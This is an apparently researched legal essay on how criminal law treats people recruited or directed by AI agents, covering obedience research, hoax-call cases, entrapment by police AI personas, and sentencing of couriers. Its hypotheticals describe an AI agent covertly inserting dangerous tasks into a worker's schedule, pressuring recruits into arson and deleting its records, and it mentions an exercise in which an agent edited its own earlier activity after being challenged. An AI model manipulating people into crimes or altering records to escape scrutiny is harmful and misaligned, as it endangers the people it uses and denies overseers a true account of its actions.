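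Warehouses use similar systems. In 2019 Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* that Amazon's software tracked how long each worker spent off task and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. Amazon said supervisors could override the software. The company had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore site for low productivity in roughly a year. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that gig workers in several countries felt pushed by ratings and bonuses to accept unsafe jobs. Workers under such systems learn to do the next task quickly and not to ask about it. An AI agent that inserts an instruction into the system can exploit that habit.

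Article 10 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to employ enough trained people to oversee their automated systems, with the authority to override them, and to review the systems' effects at least every two years. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of important automated decisions and to a review by a person, with a reply within two weeks.

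Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but few did. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted three that had (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and found that eight others, including Germany, had not even published a draft. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, added Lithuania, bringing the total to four of the 27 member states by the deadline. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, the European Commission urged the others to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". A directive does not normally bind private companies until it becomes national law, so most of the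 EU's estimated 43 million platform workers cannot yet enforce these rights against their platforms.

The directive would do little to help Cara even if she worked in Italy. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the directive covers businesses that organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. An ordinary warehouse that schedules its own staff probably would not be covered. The right to human review also applies to decisions about workers, such as suspensions, so it would not cover an instruction to switch off an alarm.

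The directive's best-known rule, the presumption that a platform worker is an employee, does not create a defence either. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) notes that the presumption does not apply in criminal cases unless a government decides that it should. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that courts applying the presumption will look at how a platform actually directs and controls people, including through automated monitoring. Records of that control could help a defence lawyer show a jury why a worker followed on-screen instructions without stopping to think.

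### Experiments on obedience

The best-known experiments on obedience are those Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. In the version he published in 1963, 40 men thought they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The other man was working with Milgram and received no shocks. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. Twenty-six of the 40 went up to 450 volts.

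In another version, the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. Only about one in five participants then continued to the strongest shock, and some gave weaker shocks than they claimed. This suggests that an authority has less power over people when it is not physically in the room, as software never is.

Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiments in 2009. He screened out people whom the experiment might harm and stopped at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to be let out. Of his 40 participants, 28 were ready to go past that point, compared with 33 of 40 in the most similar original experiment. Burger could not show how many would have gone to 450 volts.

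Critics doubt that Milgram was measuring obedience. Gina Perry, who studied his recordings, found that the experimenter often departed from the script to put more pressure on participants. When Milgram surveyed them afterwards, only 56% said they fully believed the shocks were painful. Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who believed this were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they thought the research was worthwhile. Burger's results fit that view, since nobody in his study went on after the experimenter told them they had no other choice. The 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how many employees would knowingly hurt someone because a boss told them to.

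Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes while either a human or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Twelve of the 14 people urged by the human continued to the end, compared with six of the 13 urged by the robot. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller. Lukas Lanz and colleagues ran four larger experiments with a total of 1,701 participants and consistently found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

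People trust machines more when they think the machine knows something they don't. In a 2016 study, Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a building with artificial smoke with participants inside. All 26 followed a robot to an exit they had not used before, although half of them had just watched the same robot get lost. In Vallini's terms, this robot guided people, while the robot in the file-renaming study pressed participants to continue when they wanted to stop. The instruction Cara received was more like the guidance from the robot in the smoke. The study makes it easier to believe that she suspected nothing, but it would not help someone who knew what they were being asked to do.

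### The Mount Washington call

On 9 April 2004 a man telephoned a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and said he was a police officer. He told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that an 18-year-old employee had stolen a purse, and instructed Summers to search her. The call lasted more than three hours. Summers took the young woman's clothes and kept her in the office. When Summers had to go back to work, the caller told her to find somebody else to watch the employee, and she sent for her fiancé, Walter Nix. On the caller's instructions, Nix hit the young woman and sexually assaulted her.

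Others refused to take part, including a cook and later a maintenance worker, Thomas Simms, who told Summers that something was wrong. Summers phoned her own manager, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line, and learned that the manager had been asleep. The caller then hung up.

Nix pleaded guilty to sexual abuse and other offences, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison. Summers received a year's probation after entering an Alford plea to unlawful imprisonment, which means she did not admit guilt but accepted that the evidence could convict her. Police traced the phone card used for the call to a prison guard in Florida, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in 2006. No one was punished for giving the instructions that Nix and Summers had followed.

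Nix could not have argued that he trusted the caller's authority, because no real police officer could lawfully order a sexual assault. Summers had a better argument, at least at first, because a manager may reasonably believe that the police can have a suspected thief searched. That belief became harder to defend with every hour that no officer arrived, and Simms saw through the story almost at once. Because Summers entered a plea, no court decided when her mistake stopped being honest.

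In 2007 a civil jury found that McDonald's had known about similar hoax calls to its restaurants and had not properly warned its staff. It awarded the victim $6.1 million and Summers $1.1 million, though an appeal court later reduced Summers's award. Summers was both an offender and someone her employer had failed to protect. An employee who obeys a forged instruction in a work app could be in the same position, especially if the employer knew that outsiders had broken into the app before.

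### Cara's case

Suppose Cara's schedule listed a dozen tasks for the night, including switching off the loading-bay alarm at 1.50 for a sensor test. The system had given her the same task twice that month. She is not guilty of any crime, because she had no idea that anyone was planning one, and switching off a burglar alarm for 40 minutes does not create the obvious risk of death that gross negligence manslaughter requires.

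Now suppose the schedule told her to disable the smoke detectors, chain the north fire exit while the guard was inside, and say nothing to the night manager. If she realised that somebody was planning a fire and followed the instructions anyway, an English court should convict her as an accessory to the arson. If she also knew that Finn meant to kill the guard, she is an accessory to murder. It is no defence that the instructions came through the proper system, and fear of losing her job is not duress.

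She might say she chained the door without thinking about why. If the jury believes her, she lacks the knowledge that an accessory needs. But chaining a fire exit with someone inside is dangerous whatever the reason, and an English jury could convict her of gross negligence manslaughter. Her lawyer would argue that Finn's free choice to start the fire caused the death. The prosecution would reply that fire exits exist to let people escape from fires, including deliberate ones, which seems the better argument. She could also face up to two years in prison under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employees to take reasonable care of other people at work and forbids them to interfere recklessly with safety equipment. In a state that follows the Model Penal Code, the likely charge would be negligent homicide, or manslaughter if she saw the risk and ignored it.

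Many real instructions will fall between these two. Suppose the task was new, came at an odd hour and had no technician's name attached. Cara could have looked for a matching work order or asked the night manager. If she called to check, she should have used a number she already had, not one in the message. The hoax on Summers ended as soon as Summers rang her manager directly. Failing to check does not make Cara guilty of a crime that requires knowledge, unless it amounts to wilful blindness.

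Prosecutors also cannot rely on what a check would have revealed. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly, and the boy later died of a condition that the examination would have shown. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction because a jury had to judge the risk of death on what she knew at the time, not on what she would have known if she had examined him properly. If Cara could have discovered the plan only by ringing the night manager, her failure to ring him would not be enough to convict her of manslaughter.

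The law gives some protection to employees who refuse. In England, an employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect people from danger that the employee reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Sabine Pilot v Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court allowed a deckhand to sue his employer for allegedly dismissing him because he refused to pump bilge water into the sea illegally. Such claims can take years, though, so they may not reassure someone who needs next week's wages.

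Cara's best evidence would be a copy of the instruction showing when it arrived, her earlier schedules, and any rule requiring staff to follow the system. A message to the night manager asking "Is this right?" would also help her a lot, especially if he replied that it was. She should keep copies outside the scheduling system, because an agent that could add a task to her schedule might also be able to delete it after the fire, leaving only a record that she had switched off the alarm. The agent in AISI's exercise edited its own earlier activity after someone challenged it.

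## Entrapment when the one who induced the crime was an AI

Finn has none of the defences that Eli, Dev or Cara might raise. Nobody deluded or threatened him, and he set the fire for money. But if his lawyer discovered that the agent that hired him belonged to the police, Finn could plead entrapment, on the ground that the state had induced his crime. If the agent belonged to a private company, the plea would almost certainly fail, even if the messages he received were identical.

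### Two American tests

Federal courts and most states ask whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. The Supreme Court first accepted the defence in *Sorrells v United States* (1932), where an undercover Prohibition agent had kept asking a man for liquor and appealed to him as a fellow war veteran. In *Sherman v United States* (1958), an informer pretended to be in drug withdrawal and begged another addict to help him get drugs. The Court overturned both convictions.

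The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had ordered two magazines containing pictures of naked boys, which was legal at the time. After Congress tightened the law, two government agencies wrote to him for 26 months in the names of five invented organisations and a pen pal. Some letters attacked censorship. The pen pal claimed to share whatever interests Jacobson expressed, a technique called "mirroring". When the agencies finally offered him illegal material, he ordered it.

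The Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. It held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was disposed to commit the crime *before* the government first approached him. Jacobson was clearly willing by the end, but the government might have made him willing. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that he had been offered illegal material only twice and had accepted both times. The majority acknowledged that the defence would probably have failed if agents had offered him the material at the start and he had promptly accepted.

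Other states look mainly at what the police did. Under section 2.13 of the Model Penal Code, officials entrap someone if, to obtain evidence, they use methods that create a substantial risk of persuading people who were not ready to commit the offence to commit it. The defendant's character hardly matters. He has to prove the entrapment, and he cannot use the defence against a charge that includes causing or threatening injury to a bystander. Allen (1999) traces both tests to the opinions in *Sorrells* and notes that both require inducement by government agents.

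### Stopping the trial in England

Entrapment is not a defence in England, because a person whom the police have tempted into a crime still committed it and meant to. But a judge can stop the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. In the House of Lords case *R v Looseley* (2001), Lord Nicholls gave an example of what he called "state-created crime", in which an undercover officer badgers a vulnerable addict, offering more and more money, until the addict supplies him with drugs.

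The police may give someone an "unexceptional" opportunity to offend, meaning roughly one that other people might have given him. Looseley had sold heroin to an undercover officer who telephoned and asked for it, and his conviction stood. In a linked case, officers sold a man cheap contraband cigarettes and kept asking him for heroin, although he said he wasn't interested. The Lords held that the trial judge had been entitled to stop that prosecution.

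English judges also ask why the police chose their target. The police should be investigating a real problem, though they need not suspect a particular person. Officers in Essex left an unattended van with cartons of cigarettes on view, in an area where people had been stealing from vehicles, and arrested the men who took the cigarettes. Lord Hoffmann thought this acceptable, but said it would have been an abuse of power if an officer had done the same on his own initiative where such thefts were not a problem.

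The European Court of Human Rights had taken a similar approach in *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998). Two undercover officers asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin, and he did. The court held that his trial was unfair because the officers had instigated the offence and nothing suggested that he would have committed it without them. The Lords considered English law consistent with that decision.

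### Journalists and "paedophile hunters"

Most people who talk others into crime do not work for the state. In *R v Hardwicke and Thwaites*, a newspaper reporter posing as a rich sheikh had persuaded the Earl of Hardwicke and his business partner to supply cocaine. The jury convicted both men but told the judge that it would have reached a different verdict if the law had allowed it to consider the extreme provocation. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. In 2014 a judge stopped the trial of the singer Tulisa Contostavlos over a cocaine deal that the same reporter had set up. But Stark observes in *Non-State Entrapment* that doubts about the reporter's honesty make that case a poor guide to private entrapment.

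The main English authority is the Court of Appeal's *R v TL* (2018). A man who ran a group called Predator Hunters joined a chatroom as "Bexie" and said in his profile that he was a 14-year-old girl. Someone using TL's phone arranged for Bexie to come to TL's flat for sex. The trial judge stopped the prosecution because he thought private citizens should face the same limits as the police. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, holding that the rules in *Looseley* exist to prevent misuse of state power. It said a court could still stop a case based on evidence a private person obtained through "sufficiently gross misconduct", but the judges knew of no reported case in which a higher court had done so. They added that police officers could lawfully have done what the hunter did, since he never took the lead.

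Stark thinks the Court of Appeal has this backwards. He argues that a court should try such a case only if it can reliably infer that the defendant was already offending or looking for a chance to offend. Police have training, supervision and recordings to support that inference. Amateurs usually have none of these, so Stark thinks judges should stop cases that arise from amateur operations more readily than police cases.

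### How police use AI personas

In April 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, produced with support from Wired, reported that the company Massive Blue was selling American police AI personas that talk to suspects online. Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract that included up to 50 personas, according to Liberty Nation's summary of Wired's account. The company's examples included a 14-year-old boy, a pimp and a college protester. Criminal Legal News wrote in August 2025 that the technology was unproven and that Massive Blue would not name its police clients or say how many arrests the personas had led to. Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) described a company offering such personas to departments across the country.

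In other stings, police use AI only to create or alter a picture. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) describes Connecticut officers who use software to make themselves look like minors. Cole's *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child to Lure Out* (October 2026) reported the arrest of a school maintenance worker after a sting by police in Livonia, Michigan. According to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), an officer posted an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy on a dating app and messaged the man that the boy was 15. These allegations come from an affidavit, and no court has ruled on them. Because an officer wrote the messages, a court would treat any entrapment claim much like one from an ordinary sting.

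A search in October 2026 found no court ruling on whether an AI persona had entrapped anyone. That may be partly because defendants do not always learn that they were talking to one. Finn would have the same difficulty, since he could not tell who runs an anonymous account by looking at it. His lawyer would have to ask prosecutors whether the police or anyone working for them had operated the agent.

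### Who is running the AI

| Who runs the AI | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| The police | Entrapment is a possible defence | The judge may stop the trial |
| A contractor working for the police | The same | The same |
| A private group collecting evidence | No defence | The judge may stop the trial only for gross misconduct |
| A private user who wants the crime to happen | No defence | No realistic chance of stopping the trial |
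| Nobody | No defence | No realistic chance of stopping the trial |

The same rules apply when the police hire a contractor. The informer in *Sherman* was not a government employee, and section 2.13 covers anyone "acting in cooperation with" an official. The answer is less clear if a company runs personas on its own initiative and then sells the results to the police, which looks more like Predator Hunters. But if the police keep buying, a court should ask whether they have in effect commissioned the next operation.

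An AI agent used by the police might also use methods that no officer chose. Suppose a detective tells it to find people who will commit arson for money, and it starts telling one of them that his children will go hungry if he refuses. The detective may be surprised, but a court should still treat the pressure as coming from the police, because they chose to use a system whose messages they could not predict and are relying on the evidence it produced.

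*United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994), a decision by the federal Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, supports this. A customs agent had drawn an orthodontist named Pickard into laundering money, and Pickard had brought in his associate Hollingsworth. The court held that Hollingsworth could plead entrapment too, because Pickard had passed on the government's offer without knowing where it came from. If a government is responsible for an offer passed on by an unwitting person, it should also be responsible for one delivered through its own software.

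### Whether the defence protects courts or defendants

People who want to limit entrapment to the state say its purpose is to restrain officials. A government that tempts someone into a crime and then punishes him for it is abusing its power, and a court that convicts him is helping it do so. Neither is true when the tempter is a private person or an AI that no official controls. Lord Nicholls called the involvement of the state's own agents the "crucially important difference" between entrapment and other cases where one person talks another into a crime.

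The opposing argument is that a defendant who would never have offended without skilled persuasion seems less to blame than someone who was looking for the chance, and that it should not matter who persuaded him. The jurors in *Hardwicke* apparently felt this way. The American predisposition test also seems to support this view, since it depends on what kind of person the defendant was. It is then hard to explain why a man should go free if the FBI talked him into a crime but go to prison if a gangster did.

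In *Hollingsworth*, the court held by six votes to five that the government had entrapped Pickard and a farmer named Hollingsworth. The two had failed as international bankers and were advertising a banking licence from Grenada for sale. The only person to reply was a customs agent posing as a criminal with cash to hide, and they laundered $200,000 for him. Chief Judge Posner wrote that predisposition depends partly on a person's position, so a defendant is predisposed only if a real criminal would probably have induced him had the government not done so. Pickard was willing, but he had no criminal contacts or customers, and Posner thought no real money launderer would have dealt with him.

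The dissenting judges thought willingness to commit the crime was enough to defeat an entrapment defence. Judge Coffey pointed out that Pickard had himself suggested splitting up the cash to avoid reporting rules, had searched the agent for a hidden microphone and had acquired a false passport. Judge Easterbrook wrote that being a beginner is no defence, and that prosecutors, not judges, may let a harmless offender go. Judge Ripple feared that the ruling would protect competent criminals who happened to be disorganised when an undercover agent called. The dissenters have had more influence in other circuits. Preis, in *Witch Doctors and Battleship Stalkers*, counted three other federal appeals courts that had rejected Posner's approach.

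Posner's reasoning nevertheless explains why private inducement is different. In a police sting, a court has to guess whether a real criminal would ever have recruited the defendant, but it does not have to guess when one actually did. The same is true if an AI outside state control hired Finn, because he has shown that he will burn down a building for a genuine client.

Even if no human recruiter would have been skilful enough to persuade Finn, he is no longer harmless, because AI systems that can persuade him now exist and another one could approach him next week. The skill needed to persuade him is a reason to think that his character is no worse than that of many people who never received the message. A judge can take that into account in the sentence, without telling the guard's family that nobody is guilty.

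Stark's argument would not help Finn either, even if English courts adopted it. Stark wants courts to refuse to endorse inducing crimes to produce evidence for a prosecution, but the agent's goal was to have the warehouse burned, not to investigate anyone.

### An agent that can approach thousands of people

An AI agent can approach far more people than an undercover officer, who can cultivate only a few suspects at a time. It can write to every courier on a freelance site and tailor its approach to each one, mirroring their interests as the inspector did in letters to Jacobson. In some experiments, AI has also been more persuasive than expert humans.

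How persistently a police agent tries to persuade people affects how much their acceptance proves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes to 10,000 people, of whom 100 are already willing to commit arson for money and all accept. If the agent makes one plain offer and one in 1,000 of the others also accepts, that adds about ten people, so about 91% of those who accept were willing from the start (100 out of 110). If the agent instead keeps adapting its approach until 4% of the others accept, that adds 396 people, and only about 20% of those who accept were willing from the start (100 out of 496). In the second case, prosecutors who must prove predisposition beyond reasonable doubt would need much more evidence than the defendant's acceptance.

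The police-conduct test is even harder to apply at this scale. With the plain offer, the risk that any one unwilling person will give in is only one in 1,000, which hardly seems substantial. But among 9,900 such people, somebody almost certainly will. Section 2.13 does not specify which risk matters. A court deciding one defendant's case should look mainly at the messages he received, but a police chief deciding whether to approve the operation should consider all 10,000 people.

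English judges would probably object to such an operation sooner than American ones. If the police had no reason to think that people were using the site to hire arsonists, they would be testing the honesty of strangers at random. US federal law does not require the police to suspect someone before making contact. Justice O'Connor worried that *Jacobson* would introduce such a requirement, but the majority said the decision would not affect ordinary stings.

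Posner's idea of position may also protect fewer people over time. Pickard was safe from real money launderers because none would have bothered with him. If criminals run agents that write to everyone, prosecutors can argue that one of those agents would eventually have reached almost any defendant. Prosecutors should have to show that such an agent would probably have persuaded the defendant, not just contacted him.

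### Finn's plea

If the storage company ran the agent, Finn's plea fails in both countries. American law has no defence of private entrapment. In England, the exception in *TL* covers prosecutions that rely on evidence produced by someone's gross misconduct, but the main evidence here is a burned warehouse and Finn's own messages. The size of his fee does not help him. Posner wrote that a defendant who pleads that he was offered too much money to resist is really arguing for a heavier sentence.

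Suppose instead that a detective ran the agent to catch arsonists, and that officers who meant to arrest Finn at the gate arrived too late. If the agent made one offer at an ordinary price and Finn replied "Deal", his entrapment defense should fail in an American court. LexPlug's *United States v. Leslie Mayfield Case Brief* explains that in the Seventh Circuit inducement means a request plus something else that might tempt a person not predisposed to the crime. Finn received only a request and an offer of the usual payment. Even on Posner's view he has a weak case, because setting a fire takes no special contacts or skill. In England he could still ask the judge to stop the trial if the police had no good reason to use that site.

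The result should be different if Finn refused four times in three weeks, and the agent then learned of his debts, raised its offer from $500 to $8,000 and promised the building would be empty. A federal jury should acquit him unless prosecutors can prove he was willing before the first message. An English judge should be ready to stop the arson prosecution. In *R v Moon* (2004), officers pretending to be in withdrawal pestered a reluctant addict for drugs. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction, partly because the police had not properly recorded or supervised the operation.

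Under the Code, Finn could have a defence to arson but not to a charge of killing the guard. English judges weigh police misconduct against the public interest in convicting people who commit crimes, so a judge might stop the arson charge and still let a jury try Finn for manslaughter.

The agent's logs would be better evidence than courts usually have in entrapment cases, provided the police kept all of them, including the instructions they gave the agent. The Seventh Circuit considers five things when deciding whether a defendant was predisposed: his character or reputation, who suggested the crime, whether he was offending for profit, whether he was reluctant until the government persuaded him, and what the government offered. The logs would cover all of these except his character or reputation. They would show who first mentioned fire, how often Finn said no, and what the agent wrote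 before he said yes. They might also show how many other people refused the same offer.

Prosecutors should be careful about relying on anything Finn wrote after the agent started trying to persuade him. If he joked about burning things down only after the agent had made three such jokes, he may have been copying its tone. Details he contributed himself, such as a better time of night or a way to avoid the cameras, are stronger evidence of willingness. Even then, under *Jacobson*, prosecutors must prove that he was willing before the first contact.

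The best evidence for that may come from another chatbot. Levenson (2026) reports in *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* that investigators have used ChatGPT conversations in several cases, including an arson case over the Los Angeles wildfires, and that the law does not protect them as it protects conversations with a lawyer or doctor. A question from Finn about famous fires would prove little, because plenty of law-abiding people are curious about fires. But if he had asked a chatbot how much people charge to burn down a building, a month before the agent's first message, a jury would have good reason to reject his plea.

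## Choosing the charge and the sentence

A court considers duress or entrapment only after a prosecutor has charged somebody. If the police can find the recruit but nobody behind the AI agent, the recruit is the only person the prosecutor can charge for what happened.

Under the Code for Crown Prosecutors, prosecutors in England and Wales may bring a charge only if there is a realistic prospect of conviction and a prosecution is in the public interest. In judging the public interest, they consider the harm, the suspect's part in it, and whether anyone coerced or exploited him. American prosecutors have more discretion, although in February 2025 the attorney general told federal prosecutors that they should normally charge the most serious offence they could readily prove.

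### From manslaughter to no charge

Suppose Ben knew that his parcel contained fuel for burning down the warehouse, Finn has fled abroad, and the police cannot trace the agent's user. In England, the most serious realistic charge against Ben is manslaughter. Under *Jogee*, a person who helps with a crime is guilty of manslaughter if someone dies and any sober person would have realised that the crime carried a risk of some harm. In many American states the charge could be murder. The guard's death and Ben's knowledge that there would be a fire support such a charge, but Ben spent ten minutes carrying a parcel and may never have thought about a guard.

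Helping with arson is a less serious charge that matches what Ben knew. It carries a maximum of life imprisonment in England, so the judge could still pass a heavy sentence.

A charge under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act does not require a fire. It suits a case where the police stopped the plan, or where they can't show that Ben's fuel was what burned. If his fuel did burn the warehouse down, this charge leaves out the fire, which is the most important thing that happened.

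Some recruits do not need a trial. A student who opened a few fake accounts for an AI agent, for $1 each, has committed a minor fraud. English prosecutors can offer her a conditional caution, which lets her avoid trial by admitting the offence and meeting conditions such as repaying the money. Many American prosecutors run similar diversion schemes. But an innocent person may admit an offence just to avoid the risk of a trial, so prosecutors should not offer a caution where the evidence is too weak to charge.

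Ana and Cara should face no charge. They would be more useful as witnesses, because their messages could show how the agent divided up the plan.

### Charging the person within reach

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Just Security, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, with negligent homicide. Almost three years later she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The driver bore some blame, but the offence she admitted seems much closer to what she did than the original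 charge.

A severe charge would put pressure on a recruit to plead guilty. The prosecutors' code in England forbids bringing a more serious charge just to obtain a plea to a lesser one. American law gives prosecutors more freedom. In *Bordenkircher v Hayes* (1978), a Kentucky prosecutor offered to recommend five years in prison if a man who had forged a cheque for $88.30 pleaded guilty. The prosecutor said that if the man refused, he would face a charge carrying mandatory life imprisonment because of his record. The man refused and was sentenced to life, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four.

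Before charging Ben with manslaughter, a prosecutor should ask whether she would bring the same charge if a human planner were also in custody. If she would have charged Ben only with helping an arsonist, the planner's absence is not a reason to charge him with more.

In section 4 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses AI during a break-in to further another crime. The order lists existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, but it creates no new offence and does not mention people recruited by an AI. It has no bearing on Finn or Ben, who did not break into a computer. A prosecutor might cite it against Gita, but would have to argue that Gita used the agent by lending it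 an account.

### The evidence

The most important document may be the job listing as the recruit saw it. A client can edit a listing after the crime, so investigators need a dated copy from the website. They should also check whether the recruit's phone displayed the whole text or only the first few lines.

They need the complete conversation too, preferably from both the recruit's phone and the website. If the agent told Finn, "The building is empty," the message is good evidence of what Finn believed, though it doesn't prove that the building was empty. Hearsay rules should not exclude it, since in both countries they apply to statements made by people. Payment records show what the recruit earned and whether the fee rose after he hesitated. They may also identify the owner of the payment card, who could be the user.

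Proving that an AI ran the account is harder. A website's label proves little, since RentAHuman's data marked nearly every client as human. The best evidence would be the AI company's records showing that its model produced the exact words that arrived in Ben's inbox a second later. Even then, a human might have approved each message, so investigators would also need the user's instructions. They cannot replace missing records by giving the model the same input again, because a model often gives different answers to the same input, as Just Security points out. They should ask the company to preserve its records before it deletes them.

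English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of people who ran post offices, after faulty software had made their accounts appear short. A judge should be especially cautious about an agent's own summary of what it told a recruit.

### How judges grade minor participants

Drug courier cases are the best guide to sentencing recruits, because courts have long sentenced people who carry out one risky task for a planner they barely know. The English guideline on importing drugs, the Sentencing Council's *Fraudulent evasion of a prohibition*, requires judges to assess the quantity of drugs and the offender's role.

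| Role | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Leading | Organises buying and selling on a commercial scale; has substantial influence on others; expects substantial gain |
| Significant | Manages part of the operation; recruits others; expects significant gain; has some understanding of its scale |
| Lesser | Performs a limited task under direction; acts because of pressure, grooming, naivety or exploitation; expects little gain; knows little about the scale |

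These descriptions do not require the direction or pressure to come from a human, so a courier groomed by an AI could have a lesser role under the current wording.

Many couriers have features from more than one row. No5 (2024), a set of barristers' chambers, warns that "massive differences in sentence" can depend on the role the judge chooses. In *R v Ali Haider* (2025), a cannabis case in the Court of Appeal, the defence lawyer argued that his client was on the borderline between a lesser and a significant role. The people he owed a drug debt to had pressed him into the work, he had no influence over anyone above him, and he stood to gain only the clearing of his debt. A court would face the same question about someone recruited by an AI who took the job to pay off debts.

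The role categories date from February 2012. Before then, the weight of the drugs largely determined the sentence, and a courier with a kilogram of pure cocaine could expect at least ten years after a trial. The Sentencing Council had studied 12 women convicted as drug mules. UNGASS on Drugs' *Drugs mule terms cut in new sentencing guidelines* reports that most said they had not known they were carrying drugs when they reached Britain, though some admitted they had been suspicious. Most had carried the drugs for someone they trusted, or had feared what would happen if they refused. The accounts of 12 women are weak evidence about couriers in general, but they describe the kind of person the Council wanted judges to treat more leniently. Under the current guideline, the starting point for a kilogram of cocaine is six years for someone in a lesser role.

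*Shorter sentences for drug mules* (Fleetwood, Radcliffe and Stevens, 2015), a study of the guideline's early effects, found that average prison sentences for importing or exporting Class A drugs, such as heroin and cocaine, fell after it came into force, as the Council had intended. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the guideline caused, because the people caught and the amounts they carried may also have changed. The researchers also point out that couriers can be both paid and pressured, so it is unsafe to assume that a paid courier was willing. According to Mountford Chambers, when the Council later revised the guideline, it recognised that the drug trade had become more violent and exploitative, and it added the expectation of little or no gain to the features of a lesser role.

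### One courier under two systems

Suppose a woman with no criminal record carries five kilograms of heroin through an airport on an AI agent's instructions. That quantity falls in the highest of the English sentencing guideline's four categories of harm. If she expected a large fee and had some idea of the scale of the operation, she would probably have a significant role, with a starting point of ten years and a range of nine to 12. If the agent had threatened her, paid her nothing and told her very little, she would have a lesser role, with a starting point of eight years and a range of six to nine.

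A federal judge in the United States starts from an offence level, adds or subtracts levels, and looks up the sentencing range in a table. Five kilograms of heroin, for example, starts at level 32. Section 3B1.2 of the federal guidelines subtracts four levels for a "minimal" participant, two for a "minor" one, and three for someone in between. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 833*, in force since November 2025, a courier should generally get the full four-level reduction. The Commission made the change because judges had rarely granted more than two levels and practice varied between districts.

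The calculation below assumes that she goes to trial and qualifies for the "safety valve". This rule spares some drug offenders a mandatory minimum sentence, here ten years, if they have little or no criminal record, were not violent or in charge, and tell the government everything they know. She also gets two levels off under section 4C1.1, in force since November 2023, because she has no criminal record and meets its other conditions, such as not using violence or carrying a gun.

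| Step | Ordinary participant | Paid courier | Threatened, unpaid courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level for the heroin | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Lower starting level for people with small roles | None | −2 | −2 |
| Acted from fear, unpaid, knew little | None | None | −2 |
| Safety valve | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Minimal participant | None | −4 | −4 |
| No criminal record | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Final level | 28 | 22 | 20 |
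| Guideline range | 78–97 months | 41–51 months | 33–41 months |

These ranges come from the sentencing table in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), due to take effect on 1 November 2026. The amendments keep the extra reduction for frightened, unpaid couriers. A guilty plea would reduce all the figures. In England it reduces the sentence by up to a third, so eight years could become five years and four months. In the federal system it usually lowers the offense level by three, which would bring the threatened courier's range down to 24–30 months.

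Most of the federal reduction comes from how small the courier's task was. The minimum for a paid courier is 37 months lower than for an ordinary participant, and being threatened lowers it by only another eight months. An English judge would give more weight to why she took the job. The English terms look much longer, but English prisoners usually leave prison on licence by about halfway, while federal prisoners serve most of their terms.

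### When the only planner is an AI

Outside drug cases, a recruit could lose the federal reduction because the planner was an AI. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2026), a guide by its legal staff, explains that section 3B1.2 normally applies only if the offence had at least one other "participant", meaning another person who is criminally responsible for it. Neither an AI nor someone who helped unknowingly counts. The 2025 amendment removed this requirement only for drug offences, such as carrying heroin for an agent. A woman who carried out one small part of an agent's fraud therefore cannot get the reduction unless another guilty human was involved.

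Leaving out the AI also distorts the comparison when several humans took part. To get the reduction, a defendant must show that he was substantially less to blame than the average participant. Suppose a judge scores a human planner at nine out of ten for blame, an arsonist at six and a driver at three. The average is six, and the driver's score is half of that. If the planner was an AI and the driver did exactly the same thing, the average for the two humans is 4.5, and the driver's score is two-thirds of that.

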